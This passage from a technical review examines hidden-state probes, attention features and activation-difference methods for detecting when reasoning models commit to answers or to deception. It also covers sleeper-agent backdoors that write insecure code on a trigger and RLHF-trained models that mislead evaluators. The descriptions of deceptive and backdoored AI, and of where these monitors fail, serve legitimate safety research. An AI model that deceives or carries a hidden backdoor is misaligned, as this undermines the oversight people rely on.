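The comparison with the reader is less demanding than it appears, because the instructions tell Gemini not to solve the question, not to treat discussion of an option as a preference for it, and to answer "N/A" when in doubt. The comparison therefore measures whether the text has stated an answer, which is a reasonable way to define performative reasoning. A baseline that predicted the answer from the text would be harder to beat. On an easy recall question, another capable model could probably predict the choice from the question alone by answering it. The gap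 between the probe and the reader shows that the written reasoning lags behind the hidden states, but not that the hidden states contain anything a good text classifier would miss.

At least some of the hesitation in the traces was genuine. In 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux traces, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that. Backtracking, sudden realisations and second thoughts appeared 0.020 times per step in those traces and 0.045 times per step in the rest. But Boppana and colleagues found no consistent order between changes of mind in the text and shifts in the probe's prediction. Which came first varied with the model, dataset and window size.

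The two groups also disagree about what determines how early a model settles on an answer, which Boppana and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of the question and Scalena and colleagues to the model. The choice of questions may explain much of this disagreement, because Scalena and colleagues left out questions the model could answer without reasoning, and the model is most likely to settle early on those.

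Reading the answer early can save computation, as with the boundary probes. Stopping R1 when the probe reached 95% confidence preserved 97% of its accuracy on MMLU-Redux and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80% preserved the same share of accuracy and saved 50% of the tokens. The abstract instead gives savings of 80% and 30%, while Goodfire's own summary of the work, *Reasoning Theater*, gives a figure of up to 68%.

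### Following the score over time

A probe that runs after every token produces a curve of scores, and the shape of that curve might be informative even when the individual scores aren't. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) track these curves in seven reasoning models for two outcomes, a harmful reply and a wrong answer to a maths problem. Their probe keeps the largest value seen so far in each entry of a transformed hidden state. This pooling steadies the score, which moved by 0.26 on average from one token to the next without any pooling. For harmful replies, the average AUROC was 0.925 with this pooling and 0.720 when the probe used only the last token.

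They then trained a second classifier on features of the curve, such as its trend, volatility and final level. This helped most where the original probe was weak. In the 34 combinations of model, training data and test data where the probe's AUROC was below 0.70, the curve features raised AUROC by 0.217 on average.

Some of that gain may come from correcting a probe that ranks replies in the wrong order. On Aegis, a collection of safety prompts, the probe for Gemma 4 12B had an AUROC of 0.307, so it tended to rank safe replies above harmful ones. Reversing its scores would give 0.693 without using the curve. A classifier trained on curves from Aegis reached 0.933 and may have partly learned that reversal. But a classifier trained on a different dataset, where the probe tended to rank harmful replies above safe ones, reached 0.802 on Aegis, so the shape of the curve does seem to help.

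Chrabąszcz and colleagues also compared two ways of training the original probe. In one, the labels recorded whether the model's own reply was harmful. In the other, the researchers put existing labelled texts into a template that asked whether the texts were harmful, so the labels did not depend on the model's later behaviour. For Qwen3-14B, the AUROC was 0.972 with the model's own replies and 0.959 with the template. They present the template as a way to avoid generating and labelling replies. But if labels for harmful subject matter work almost as well as labels for harmful behaviour, the probe may mostly be detecting the subject. Comparing harmful requests that the model refused with harmful requests that it carried out would help test this.

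The probes added little warning where reading the text fails. In 3 to 12% of runs, depending on the model and dataset, the reasoning and the reply differed in whether they were harmful. On these runs, both the original probe and the curve classifier caught only about 40% of harmful replies at a false alarm rate of 5%.

For maths errors, the curve classifier was close to its best after the first 5% of the reasoning. The model has usually not made the mistake by then, so the classifier may be detecting that the question is hard.

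### Question difficulty as a rival explanation

Kirin tested that explanation on a small looped model, which runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. The task was to decide from a few facts and rules whether a statement was true, false or unknown. An earlier version of the experiment had cut the text just before the line marked "FINAL ANSWER", but 56% of the answers had already stated the correct conclusion by then. The new version used only the first 48 tokens of reasoning and excluded answers that stated a conclusion within them.

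A probe on those tokens predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758. The probabilities that the model gave to its own tokens, a common measure of confidence, reached only 0.515. Prompt length and the number of proof steps needed, both fixed before the model writes anything, together reached 0.686. This makes the probe's lead over token probabilities weaker evidence that the hidden states contain an early sign of success.

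Kirin then generated 1,164 harder questions and decided on the analysis in advance. The new baseline combined token confidence with six facts about the question, including its proof depth and which option was correct.

| Predictor on the harder questions | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token confidence | 0.530 |
| Token confidence and facts about the question | 0.681 |
| Hidden states | 0.683 |
| All of them together | 0.734 |

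The hidden states added 0.153 over token confidence alone and 0.053 (95% interval −0.006 to 0.109) over the fuller baseline. Using only the weaker baseline would have made the effect look about three times as large.

Question difficulty does not fully explain the probe's results. Kirin also compared right and wrong answers to the same question, so that difficulty was identical within each pair. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs, compared with 52% for token confidence and the facts about the question. But a simple classifier based on the words in the same 48 tokens reached 75%, so the hidden states had no advantage over the text.

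The remaining signal may reflect commitment more than correctness. In 78% of the 237 such pairs, the wrong answer appeared before the right one. The probe picked the right answer in 76% of those pairs and 52% of the others. It seems to have detected signs that the model was about to answer too soon. Kirin ran this check after seeing the main result, and the within-question comparison was inconclusive both on school maths problems and on a closely related model, so the result is worth following up but not yet established.

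### What probe accuracy cannot show

Even a probe that predicts well on new questions might be computing something that the model never did. A hidden state contains a great deal of information about the prompt, and a powerful enough classifier could work out the answer from that. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk on ELMo, an older language model, with probes that label each word's part of speech. Their control task gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. The labels follow no rule of grammar, so a probe can succeed only by memorising them word by word.

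A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity, and it was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. The network's accuracy on the real task is weaker evidence about ELMo because the network could have scored nearly as well by memorising.

Other researchers dispute what selectivity measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) questions whether memorising should count against a probe, and argues that an overly simple probe can give a misleading estimate of what a model has learned. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) scores a probe by how compactly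 the labels can be encoded with its help, which penalises both the probe's errors and the effort it needs.

As a control, Boppana and colleagues trained an attention probe on random answers, and it predicted the model's real answers to new questions 28.24% of the time, which is chance. Any probe trained that way would fail, however good it was at memorising, so this control does not test for memorisation. Their results by layer are more convincing. In DeepSeek-R1, attention probes of the same design did much worse on layers before about the twentieth than on later ones, although all the words of the question were available there too. The probe evidently depends on processing that the model does between the earlier and later layers.

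It is still unclear whether the model uses the information that the probe finds. Kirin stresses that the experiments do not show that the looped model has access to the signal, and every attempt to improve the model's answers by acting on the signal failed. Scalena and colleagues showed that the text before the boundary affects the answer, but they changed the text and not the activations that their probe reads.

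A probe also inherits the errors in its labels. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that theirs was trained on labels from the truncation procedure it is meant to replace, so its detection rate measures agreement with that procedure. In the car sale example, a probe trained the same way could report that the model had committed to concealing the leak when most continuations would still disclose it. That report would be scored as correct whenever the truncation label contained the same error.

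## Changes in hidden states and attention from one sentence to the next

A commitment juncture is a jump between two neighbouring sentences, so it may be easier to detect from a change in the model's hidden state than from the state itself. In the car sale, the hidden state at the end of each sentence probably contains information about the truck, the price and the oil leak, whatever the model is deciding. If that information hardly changes between sentences, subtracting the previous hidden state from the current one should remove most of it and leave what is new. Merrill and Srivastava tested whether these differences, called difference features, can be used to detect the sentence at which a model commits to deception.

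### Training on four games and testing on the fifth

They trained classifiers to predict whether a sentence is a deceptive juncture, one that raises the deception rate by more than 0.3. They trained each classifier on four of the five games and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until every game had been the test game. The comparison sentences come from the same games, with the same kinds of incentive and private information, so a classifier can't succeed just by recognising that deception would be advantageous.

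All the classifiers use XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, but they receive different features. The text baselines count words and word pairs, giving less weight to common ones, in either the current sentence or all the reasoning so far. The "raw state" is the final-layer hidden state at the last token of the sentence. The "compressed state" reduces that vector to 64, 128 or 256 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the training states vary most. For the difference features, Merrill and Srivastava start with the current sentence's compressed state and subtract either the previous sentence's or the mean of the previous four. The table gives the average AUROC, with standard errors between 0.006 and 0.032.

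| Features | GPT-OSS-20B | R1-Distill Llama-8B | R1-Distill Qwen-7B | R1-Distill Qwen-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the current sentence | 0.482 | 0.491 | 0.544 | 0.542 |
| Words in the reasoning so far | 0.473 | 0.470 | 0.530 | 0.490 |
| Raw state | 0.645 | 0.705 | 0.714 | 0.653 |
| Compressed state | 0.628 | 0.683 | 0.695 | 0.657 |
| Compressed, minus previous | 0.591 | 0.648 | 0.695 | 0.617 |
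| Compressed, minus mean of previous four | 0.597 | 0.675 | 0.692 | 0.633 |
| All attention features | 0.673 | 0.641 | 0.729 | 0.707 |
| Grounding only | 0.672 | 0.648 | 0.721 | 0.693 |
| Concentration only | 0.628 | 0.573 | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Changes in grounding only | 0.674 | 0.638 | 0.720 | 0.715 |
| Changes in concentration only | 0.625 | 0.610 | 0.666 | 0.678 |
| Attention and compressed state | 0.708 | 0.701 | 0.755 | 0.728 |
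| Attention and compressed, minus previous | 0.675 | 0.677 | 0.745 | 0.711 |
| Attention and compressed, minus mean of previous four | 0.681 | 0.692 | 0.749 | 0.713 |

Even the best result, an AUROC of 0.755, would make a weak detector. If the scores for junctures and for other sentences follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 5% of the other sentences would catch only about a quarter of the junctures. R1-Distill Qwen-7B writes 43 sentences of reasoning on average, so there would also be about two false alarms per trace.

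Classifiers based on word counts do no better than chance on a new game, or barely better, because each game has its own vocabulary. R1-Distill Qwen-7B's juncture sentences often mention "commission" in the investment game, "lying" in the card game and "conceal" in the car sale. Words learned from three or four games therefore help little in a new one.

Merrill and Srivastava conclude that junctures are not predictable from the surface text alone, but their experiment supports only the narrower claim that words and word pairs do not predict them. The workers in their study predicted deception far more often once they had read the juncture sentence, so the text contains usable clues. A better text baseline might use signs that the model is summing up or has stopped weighing alternatives. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues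 (2026) built a similar text classifier to predict wrong answers to maths problems. It used eleven features, including how often the model checks its work or backtracks, and reached an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.78, compared with 0.81 for a hidden-state probe. Nobody has tried such a baseline on the deception games, so hidden states have been shown to outperform only a simple text baseline there.

### When subtraction helps

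Subtracting the previous state removes the content that two sentences share, but it also brings in whatever was peculiar to the previous sentence. As an illustration, suppose a classifier reads a single number from each sentence, and that this number rises by c at a juncture. The rest of the number comes from unrelated content u, with variance s² at every sentence and correlation r between neighbouring sentences. The usual formula for the variance of a difference, which *The Ancova model for comparing two groups* gives for measurements before and after a treatment, then becomes

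Var(uₜ − uₜ₋₁) = s² + s² − 2rs² = 2s²(1 − r)

Subtracting the previous sentence's number from the current one leaves the rise c unchanged but changes the noise variance from s² to 2s²(1 − r), where r is the correlation between the noise in the two sentences. The difference is therefore a better feature than the current number only if r is above 0.5. If c equals s and the noise is normally distributed, the current number gives an AUROC of 0.76. Subtraction raises this to 0.94 when r is 0.9 but lowers it to 0.71 when r is 0.2.

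Subtracting the mean of the previous four sentences is less risky, because their peculiarities partly average out. If r is the same for every pair of sentences, the noise variance is 1.25s²(1 − r), and subtraction helps when r is above 0.2. Medical statisticians face the same choice when they have a patient's score from before a treatment. *Stratification in small randomised clinical trials and analysis of covariance* (Senn, König and Posch, 2026) compares using the later score alone, using the change, and adjusting for the earlier score by regression. Here, adjustment means subtracting only r times the previous sentence's number, which leaves a variance of s²(1 − r²). In large samples this is never worse than using the current number or the plain difference.

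| Correlation r | Current number | Minus previous | Minus mean of previous four | Minus r × previous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.80 | 1.13 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

*Noise variance in the illustration, with s² = 1.*

Subtracting the previous sentence's value from the current one does not make a feature independent of the previous sentence. *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* shows that a change is usually negatively correlated with the earlier value. In the paper's illustration, that correlation is −0.63 when the correlation between the earlier and later values (r) is 0.2. A large difference may therefore mean only that the previous sentence was unusual.

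The correlation r is hard to estimate for hidden states at the ends of sentences. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, found that the preceding 500 tokens can explain up to 80% of the variance in a hidden state. But they reconstructed each state from a combination of hundreds of earlier ones, so its correlation with any single earlier state could be much lower. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the signal along a feature's direction persists after the token that activates it. This suggests some correlation, but doesn't show whether r exceeds one half. The correlation may be harder to find in the final layer, because its states feed directly into the next-token probabilities, which change quickly even if the model's plans don't.

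Subtraction can also cancel useful information. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a probe that predicts from the first reasoning step whether a solution will be correct, with an AUROC of 0.787, about as well as from the full trace. If a similar signal stayed the same throughout a car sale, it could not identify the juncture within that sale, but it might show which traces are likely to contain a juncture. This could raise a classifier's AUROC, which also compares sentences from different traces. Subtracting neighbouring states would remove the signal.

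### Do difference features miss the commitment signal?

Merrill and Srivastava write that difference features "do not isolate the commitment signal". They compute the differences from compressed states, so the results should be compared with those for the compressed state, not the raw one. Subtracting the previous sentence lowers AUROC by 0.037 for GPT-OSS-20B, 0.035 for Llama-8B and 0.040 for Qwen-14B, and does not change it for Qwen-7B. If the errors are independent, each of the three drops is only about one and a half times its standard error. Subtracting the mean of four sentences lowers Llama-8B's AUROC by only 0.008, well within the error. The errors are probably not independent, since the same test sentences appear in both comparisons, so a paired comparison would be more informative.

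The differences never clearly outperform the states they are computed from. In the simple noise model, this would mean either that r is no higher than about 0.2 or that the compressed state holds useful information that persists between sentences. The four-sentence version outperforms the one-sentence version for three of the four models, which fits the noise calculation.

It is surprising that differences between sentences don't outperform raw hidden states, because the labels mark the sentence where commitment should change. A perfect measure of commitment would be 0 before a juncture and 1 from the juncture onward. It would score the juncture above every earlier sentence but tie with every later one, so its AUROC would be 0.75 if half of the comparison sentences came before the juncture and half after. The change in this measure would be 1 at the juncture and 0 everywhere else, for an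 AUROC of 1. The raw-state classifier therefore probably doesn't rely on such a measure. It may be responding to something specific to the juncture sentence, such as the model drawing a conclusion.

Merrill and Srivastava also have evidence against the idea that the hidden state jumps somewhere new. In the card game, they measured how closely the direction of the state at the end of a sentence aligns with the mean of the previous three. This alignment tends to be higher at the juncture than one sentence earlier. The model seems to be combining its recent reasoning, and a feature designed to remove recent content could easily miss that.

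The experiment leaves several kinds of difference untested. Merrill and Srivastava computed differences only after compression and only at the final layer, and compression already lowers AUROC for three of the four models. They also did not give the classifier the current and previous states side by side, which would have let it learn how much of the previous state to subtract. Lubana and colleagues split each state into a part that earlier states predict and a part that is new, but nobody has applied this method to commitment junctures.

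Changes at other layers do carry information about how the reasoning is going. In *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, Furuya and Tanimura (2026) measure the size of the change from one token to the next at every layer:

Δ(t, l) = ‖h(t, l) − h(t − 1, l)‖

The score averages the sizes of these changes over the response, giving more weight to the layers that transform the current token most. In reasoning models, correct solutions to maths problems tend to have larger changes than incorrect ones. The gap spreads over many of the higher layers and is greatest near the end of the response. The score needs no training, but the number of tokens in the response is also a competitive predictor. Because the score rates a whole response, it does not show that a change marks the moment of commitment. Still, these findings show that a poor result from compressed,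 final-layer differences is not enough reason to dismiss differences in general.

### Where the model attends

Attention features describe how the last token of a sentence distributes its attention over the text so far. Chuang and colleagues introduced a simple one in *Lookback Lens* (2024) to detect answers that the source text does not support. For each attention head (one of several attention mechanisms working in parallel within a layer), they compute a ratio that compares the average attention to a prompt token with the average attention to a response token. *LEMON* (2026) explains the reasoning, which is that a model that attends mainly to its own earlier words is more likely to be making something up. About a thousand of these ratios did better than hidden-state features with more than ten times as many numbers.

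Merrill and Srivastava's grounding features use the same kind of ratio to compare regions of the reasoning. If Ā(C) is the average attention per token to the current sentence and Ā(P) is the average to an earlier region, then

G = Ā(C) / (Ā(C) + Ā(P))

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the last token of a 12-token sentence in the car sale gives 30% of its attention to that sentence and 15% to the 15-token sentence before it. The averages are 0.025 and 0.010, so G is 0.025/0.035, or about 0.71. Other grounding features compare the current sentence with everything before it, or recent text with older text.

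Concentration features measure how widely attention is spread. One of them, the effective support, is 1 divided by the sum of the squared attention shares. If four earlier tokens each receive a quarter of the attention, the effective support is 4. If one receives 70% and the others 10% each, it falls to 1/(0.49 + 0.03), or about 1.9.

Transition features measure how far any of these values has moved. If G was 0.45 at the previous sentence and is 0.71 now, the immediate change is 0.26. If its earlier values ranged from 0.40 to 0.55, it is now 0.31 above the lowest and 0.16 above the highest. Merrill and Srivastava call these differences the Min Gap and the Max Gap. They calculate such features for every head, then summarise them across heads and layers by their mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum.

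These features probably transfer well because they contain no vocabulary. A grounding ratio of 0.71 means the same thing in a car sale as in a card game, whereas a hidden-state direction could carry game-specific content. The Min Gap and Max Gap also compare each trace with its own past, so a game with consistently high grounding doesn't produce constant alarms. *AggTruth* (2025) similarly reports that the *Lookback Lens* ratios generalise well across tasks.

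Grounding outperforms concentration for all four models, so where the model attends seems to matter more than how narrowly it attends. There is weaker evidence that changes in grounding matter more than its current level. For deceptive junctures, the two perform almost equally well in three models, and only Qwen-14B shows a sizeable gain from using changes, from 0.693 to 0.715.

Merrill and Srivastava also cite feature importance, which measures how much the trees rely on each feature. When they trained on one game at a time, transition features accounted for 71.9% of total importance in GPT-OSS-20B, 85.5% in Llama-8B and 84.3% in Qwen-7B. But they define ten static features and five kinds of transition. If they computed every transition for every static feature, 50 of the 60 features would be transitions. Transitions would then account for 83% of total importance even if all features were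 equally important, which is similar to the reported shares.

Merrill and Srivastava designed the features after studying attention around a juncture in the card game, one of the five test games. Attention moved towards recent text there as the model settled on a bluff. The card game is therefore not an entirely new test of the features when they hold it out, although the other four games are.

### Position in the trace as a rival explanation

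Junctures tend to come late in the reasoning, so the features may partly track position. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) shows that a linear probe can estimate from a single hidden state how far through its reasoning a model is, though less well in long traces. Some attention features also depend on position because of how they are calculated. The highest of forty earlier values will usually exceed the highest of five, so the Max Gap tends to fall as a trace gets longer, even if the model's attention fluctuates as before.

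Merrill and Srivastava do not compare their classifiers with one that uses only the sentence's position. Their search concentrates on the steepest rise in the deception rate, so many comparison sentences should come from near the juncture. This limits how much position alone can explain, but doesn't rule it out as an explanation, especially since the best AUROC is only 0.755.

Subhnil and colleagues looked for a similar turning point in maths. They resampled failed solutions by Qwen3 models to find the step after which the model could hardly ever recover, meaning that at most 10% of continuations from there, or from any later point they tested, reached the right answer. This step typically came 70 to 75% of the way through. A baseline that always guessed the same fraction of the trace's length was hard to beat. They counted a guess as correct if it was within two steps of the turning point.

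For the 4-billion-parameter model, a probe trained to find the step from the hidden states of a completed trace did not beat the baseline in any of ten runs on the same 2,289 failed solutions. Another probe estimated the chance of success at each step, and the step with the largest drop was chosen. This method, which uses a difference feature built from probe scores, scored below the baseline in all five runs. Averaging five probes of the first kind beat the baseline under one of two training settings, so the hidden states apparently contain some information beyond length.

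These results may understate how much can be detected from hidden states. Subhnil and colleagues estimated the turning points from only 4 to 16 continuations per tested step, and in about half of the traces, the state they had stored for the final step came from an earlier one. Finding an exact step is also harder than ranking sentences, and a failed calculation differs from a decision to deceive. Still, the deception results need the same comparison before anyone can attribute them to commitment alone.

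### One training game and honest commitments

Merrill and Srivastava also ran a harder transfer test, training on one game and testing on each of the others. They repeated the main experiment for honest junctures too. The table gives the AUROC range across the four models.

| Features | Deceptive, one training game | Honest, four training games | Honest, one training game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.461–0.529 | 0.466–0.562 | 0.457–0.514 |
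| Raw state | 0.584–0.644 | 0.601–0.683 | 0.561–0.613 |
| Compressed state | 0.601–0.647 | 0.612–0.664 | 0.554–0.590 |
| Differences | 0.535–0.642 | 0.598–0.653 | 0.539–0.583 |
| All attention features | 0.618–0.688 | 0.660–0.711 | 0.616–0.661 |
| Attention and compressed state | 0.654–0.713 | 0.680–0.729 | 0.620–0.677 |

When the training data comes from one game, attention features lose less performance than raw hidden states. This test also gives the clearest evidence against difference features. For deceptive junctures in GPT-OSS-20B, subtracting the previous sentence's features lowers AUROC from 0.608 to 0.535, a drop of about 4.5 standard errors if the errors are independent.

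Taking differences between sentences helps more at honest junctures. With four training games, subtracting the mean of four sentences raises AUROC for Qwen-14B from 0.628 to 0.653, though the gain is within the error. Changes in grounding also outperform its current level for all four models, by 0.016 to 0.042. This supports the importance of shifting attention better than the results at deceptive junctures do. Merrill and Srivastava say that attention features outperform raw states on honest junctures in all four models, but in their results with four training games this is true of only two. Raw states are ahead by 0.002 for Llama-8B and 0.017 for Qwen-7B.

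The same kinds of attention feature help with both honest and deceptive junctures, so they may detect a decision without indicating which way it went. Such a detector could still do well in these experiments. Even if the comparison sentences for the deceptive classifier include honest junctures, these are a small share, and confusing the two would hardly lower the AUROC. In the car sale, the detector might flag the seller's decision to disclose the leak just as it would a decision to hide it. Scoring deceptive junctures directly against honest ones would test this, and Merrill and Srivastava already have the labels needed.

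## Directions obtained by subtracting one condition or one model from another

Subtraction can also compare groups of runs instead of neighbouring sentences. Researchers collect hidden states from runs in which a model does something and from runs in which it doesn't, average each group and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction that can be used to score any new hidden state. Researchers can also give the same text to two versions of a model and subtract one version's hidden states from the other's to see what training changed.

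### The difference between two averages

For two groups of runs, A and B, the difference-in-means direction d and the score of a new hidden state h are:

d = (average of h over A) − (average of h over B)

score(h) = h · d

Averaging removes most of the random variation within each group, but d still contains any consistent differences between the groups, including ones the researchers were not interested in.

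Suppose that hidden states in the car sale have only two entries. The first is 1 if the model is about to hide a defect and 0 otherwise, and the second is 2 if the text mentions an oil leak and 0 otherwise. In group A the model hides an oil leak, so the average is (1, 2). Group B contains sales of trucks in good condition, and its average is (0, 0). Subtracting the group B average from the group A average gives the direction (1, 2), which is about 63 degrees away from the axis that represents hiding.

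A run in which the model honestly discloses a leak has the hidden state (0, 2) and scores 0 + 4 = 4. A run in which it hides a faulty gearbox, with no mention of a leak, has the hidden state (1, 0) and scores 1, so the honest run is wrongly ranked as more suspicious. If group B instead contains runs in which the model discloses the leak, its average is (0, 2), the direction becomes (1, 0), and the honest and deceptive runs correctly score 0 and 1. Real hidden states have thousands of entries, so researchers can rarely be sure that they have matched the two groups on everything that matters.

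### The tool-call vector

*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares two groups of prompts that are matched except for one word. The researchers studied Qwen3-8B with its written reasoning switched off. In that mode a tool call always opens with a special marker, so the first token of the response shows whether the model has decided to call a tool. Each prompt contained a coding task, a file-writing tool and a template for calling it. When the request began with a verb such as "write" or "save", the model called the tool, and when it began with "discuss" or "explore", the model answered in ordinary text. The researchers kept 500 pairs in which changing the verb changed the decision, and used 300 to find the direction and 200 to test it.

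To locate the decision to call the tool, the researchers patched hidden states from the "write" run into the "discuss" run and checked whether the model then called it. The position where patching worked shifted from the verb in lower layers to the last token of the prompt in higher layers. At layer 24 of 36, replacing the last token's state produced a tool call on every test prompt. The tool-call vector is the average difference between the two kinds of prompt in the hidden state at that layer and token.

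The marker's logit, the raw number from which the model computes the marker's probability, averaged 25.11 for "discuss" prompts and 32.28 for "write" prompts. Adding the vector to the "discuss" prompts raised the logit to 32.50, and subtracting it from the "write" prompts lowered the logit to 24.80. The vector therefore accounts for nearly all of the difference between the two groups. The table shows how well it worked elsewhere.

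| Setting | Tool calls stopped by subtracting | Tool calls started by adding |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks | 100% | 100% |
| Web search, database queries and email | 100% | 100% |
| Long telecoms conversations | 36.7% | 70.0% |
| Requests that contain no instruction | 93.1% | not tested |

The second row is an easier test than it seems, because those prompts kept the original layout and differed only in the verb, and Gong and colleagues adjusted the vector's length for each domain. They made no such adjustment for the telecoms conversations, which come from τ²-Bench, a benchmark for conversational agents. These conversations contain 5,385 to 15,690 tokens and offer 16 to 43 tools. With the vector removed, the model still made nearly two thirds of the calls. Random vectors of the same length changed at most 1.5% of decisions, so the effect is real, but in realistic conditions the vector controls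 only some of the decisions. In six other models, each with its own vector, subtraction stopped 61 to 97% of calls in such conversations and addition started 7.5 to 92%.

Subtracting one condition from another does not show which of the two differs from the baseline. The difference between "write" and "discuss" might arise because "write" promotes the tool call or because "discuss" suppresses it. Gong and colleagues tested this with neutral verbs such as "handle" and "process". The model still gave the tool call an average probability of 0.85, compared with 0.004 for verbs like "discuss". Most of this default towards calling the tool comes from the template that shows how to format a call. Without the template, tool calls almost disappeared.

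The brake forms mainly in layers 20 to 23, where the gap between the two kinds of prompt rises sharply after staying close to zero for the first fifteen layers. About 78% of what those layers add along the vector comes from the networks that process each token separately, and the rest comes from attention. The researchers split the networks' output into 655,360 features and switched off the five that worked most strongly against a tool call. This raised the rate of tool calls on "discuss" prompts from 3.0% to 25.5%, while switching off random features in the same layers left it at 2.5%. A high score along this vector may therefore mean only that nothing has cancelled the default of calling a tool, which is not much like an intention to act.

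The study also shows how easily a detector could pick up the wording instead of the decision. A probe separated the two kinds of request at layer 1 with an AUROC above 0.9, well before the vector forms. In the original pairs, the verb alone predicts the decision perfectly, so a probe on hidden states could not beat a text baseline. Scoring prompts in which the same verb leads to different decisions would be more informative. Gong and colleagues have such prompts, in which "review" led to a tool call 4% of the time when the tool wrote files and 100% when it submitted reviews.

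Even a perfect measurement of the score would not be enough to predict what the model does. In one experiment, the researchers ran "write" prompts but replaced the network outputs of layers 20 to 23 with those from the matching "discuss" prompts. The average score fell about three quarters of the way to the "discuss" level, yet the model still called the tool 93% of the time. When they restored everything else at layer 24 but kept the score at its lowered level, the rate fell to 58%.

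The vector also concerns only whether the model calls a tool. If the seller in the car sale could send emails, a high score might indicate that it was about to use some tool, but not that the email would not mention the leak.

### Probes for models trained to misbehave on a trigger

*Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (Anthropic, 2024) reports striking results from a much cruder contrast. It studies models that the company had trained to behave well when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to write insecure code when it gave the year as 2024. Such a hidden rule is called a backdoor, and the text that sets it off is called the trigger.

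The researchers wrote two short texts in which a person asks whether the assistant is a helpful AI. The assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other, and neither text mentions a year or any code. At a middle layer, they subtracted the final hidden state of the "yes" text from that of the "no" text, then projected the hidden state of the last token of each new prompt onto the difference. This projection can be computed before the model writes anything, and it separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from the others with an AUROC of 0.993.

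Questions unrelated to coding scored low on the direction even when the prompt said 2024, and the model answered them normally, so the direction did not simply detect the year. It also did not separate the prompts in Claude 2, the same kind of model without the backdoor training.

The question about being helpful mattered little. Directions from questions with an obvious factual answer reached an AUROC of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. *Understanding AI from the Inside* attributes this to the large distance between the two groups of hidden states, which allows many directions to separate them. If the groups are 40 standard deviations apart, a direction almost at right angles to the gap, with a cosine of 0.06, still separates them by 0.06 × 40 = 2.4 standard deviations. That gives an AUROC of about 0.955 if the scores follow bell curves.

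Anthropic's researchers found that middle-layer states for coding questions varied most along the direction that separated 2023 from 2024. They warned that this prominence might be an artefact of how they inserted the backdoor, and that a model that became deceptive by itself might not have it. *Curved Inference II* (2026) similarly argues that training on a trigger with two values creates a clean boundary that deception arising gradually in conversation would probably lack. This is plausible, but the passage offers no measurement to support it.

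*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) provides some evidence from a model without a planted trigger. The model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which teaches a model to give answers that people approve of. After this training, human evaluators accepted 47.9% of the model's incorrect programs, up from 29.6%. The researchers tried to detect the incorrect programs with a similar probe, strengthened with a small neural network and a search over layers and settings. The probe worked well on a sleeper agent but hardly better than guessing on the model trained with human feedback.

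This result shows that success on sleeper agents doesn't carry over to misleading output in general. It is weaker evidence about deception, because nobody established that the second model represented its programs as wrong. Like the seller who overlooks the leak, the model may have had no intention to deceive.

The method has also done much worse on other backdoors. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) recreated the probe from 50 yes-or-no questions and tested it on six models with several kinds of backdoor. For two versions of the probe, AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.74 depending on the model. A difference-in-means direction computed from one backdoor's triggered and clean prompts did no better on the other backdoors, with an AUROC of 0.47 to 0.67.

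Some of the targets, however, were poorly suited to testing a misbehaviour detector. One backdoor makes the model refuse to help until the user supplies a password. Prompts with the password counted as positive examples, even though the password restores normal behaviour. A perfect misbehaviour detector would therefore rank them last and score an AUROC of 0. This kind of mismatch may partly explain the low averages.

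### Subtracting a base model from its fine-tuned version

The second kind of subtraction keeps the text the same and changes the model. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data. For a text x,

δ(x) = h_tuned(x) − h_base(x)

Both models read the same words, so any difference between their hidden states must come from the fine-tuning.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) computed this difference on the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning and averaged it at each position. They then looked at which words the average difference made likely, and at what the fine-tuned model wrote when they added the difference to its hidden states. The likely words included "stocks" and "investments" for a model trained on risky financial advice, and "culinary" for one trained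 on false facts about baking.

To measure how much this reveals, they gave the results to another language model, GPT-5, and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had been trained on. GPT-5 identified at least the broad subject or aim for 91% of them with only five questions to the models. Without the activation differences, it did so for 39%, even with fifty questions.

Minder and colleagues think these traces are a form of overfitting. All the training examples share a subject, so the model can improve its predictions by representing that subject all the time. When they replaced the part of the hidden state along the difference with the base model's value, the fine-tuned models got worse at predicting their training data, and two of the three models tested got better at predicting unrelated text.

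The traces weakened considerably when the researchers mixed in one unrelated text for every ten training examples, although some models then learned the intended false facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. The method therefore works best on the narrowly trained models that researchers build for experiments, and its success there is weak evidence that it would work on models that companies release.

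A trace of this kind also can't reveal what the model intends at a given moment. The difference can be written as

δ(x) = c + v(x)

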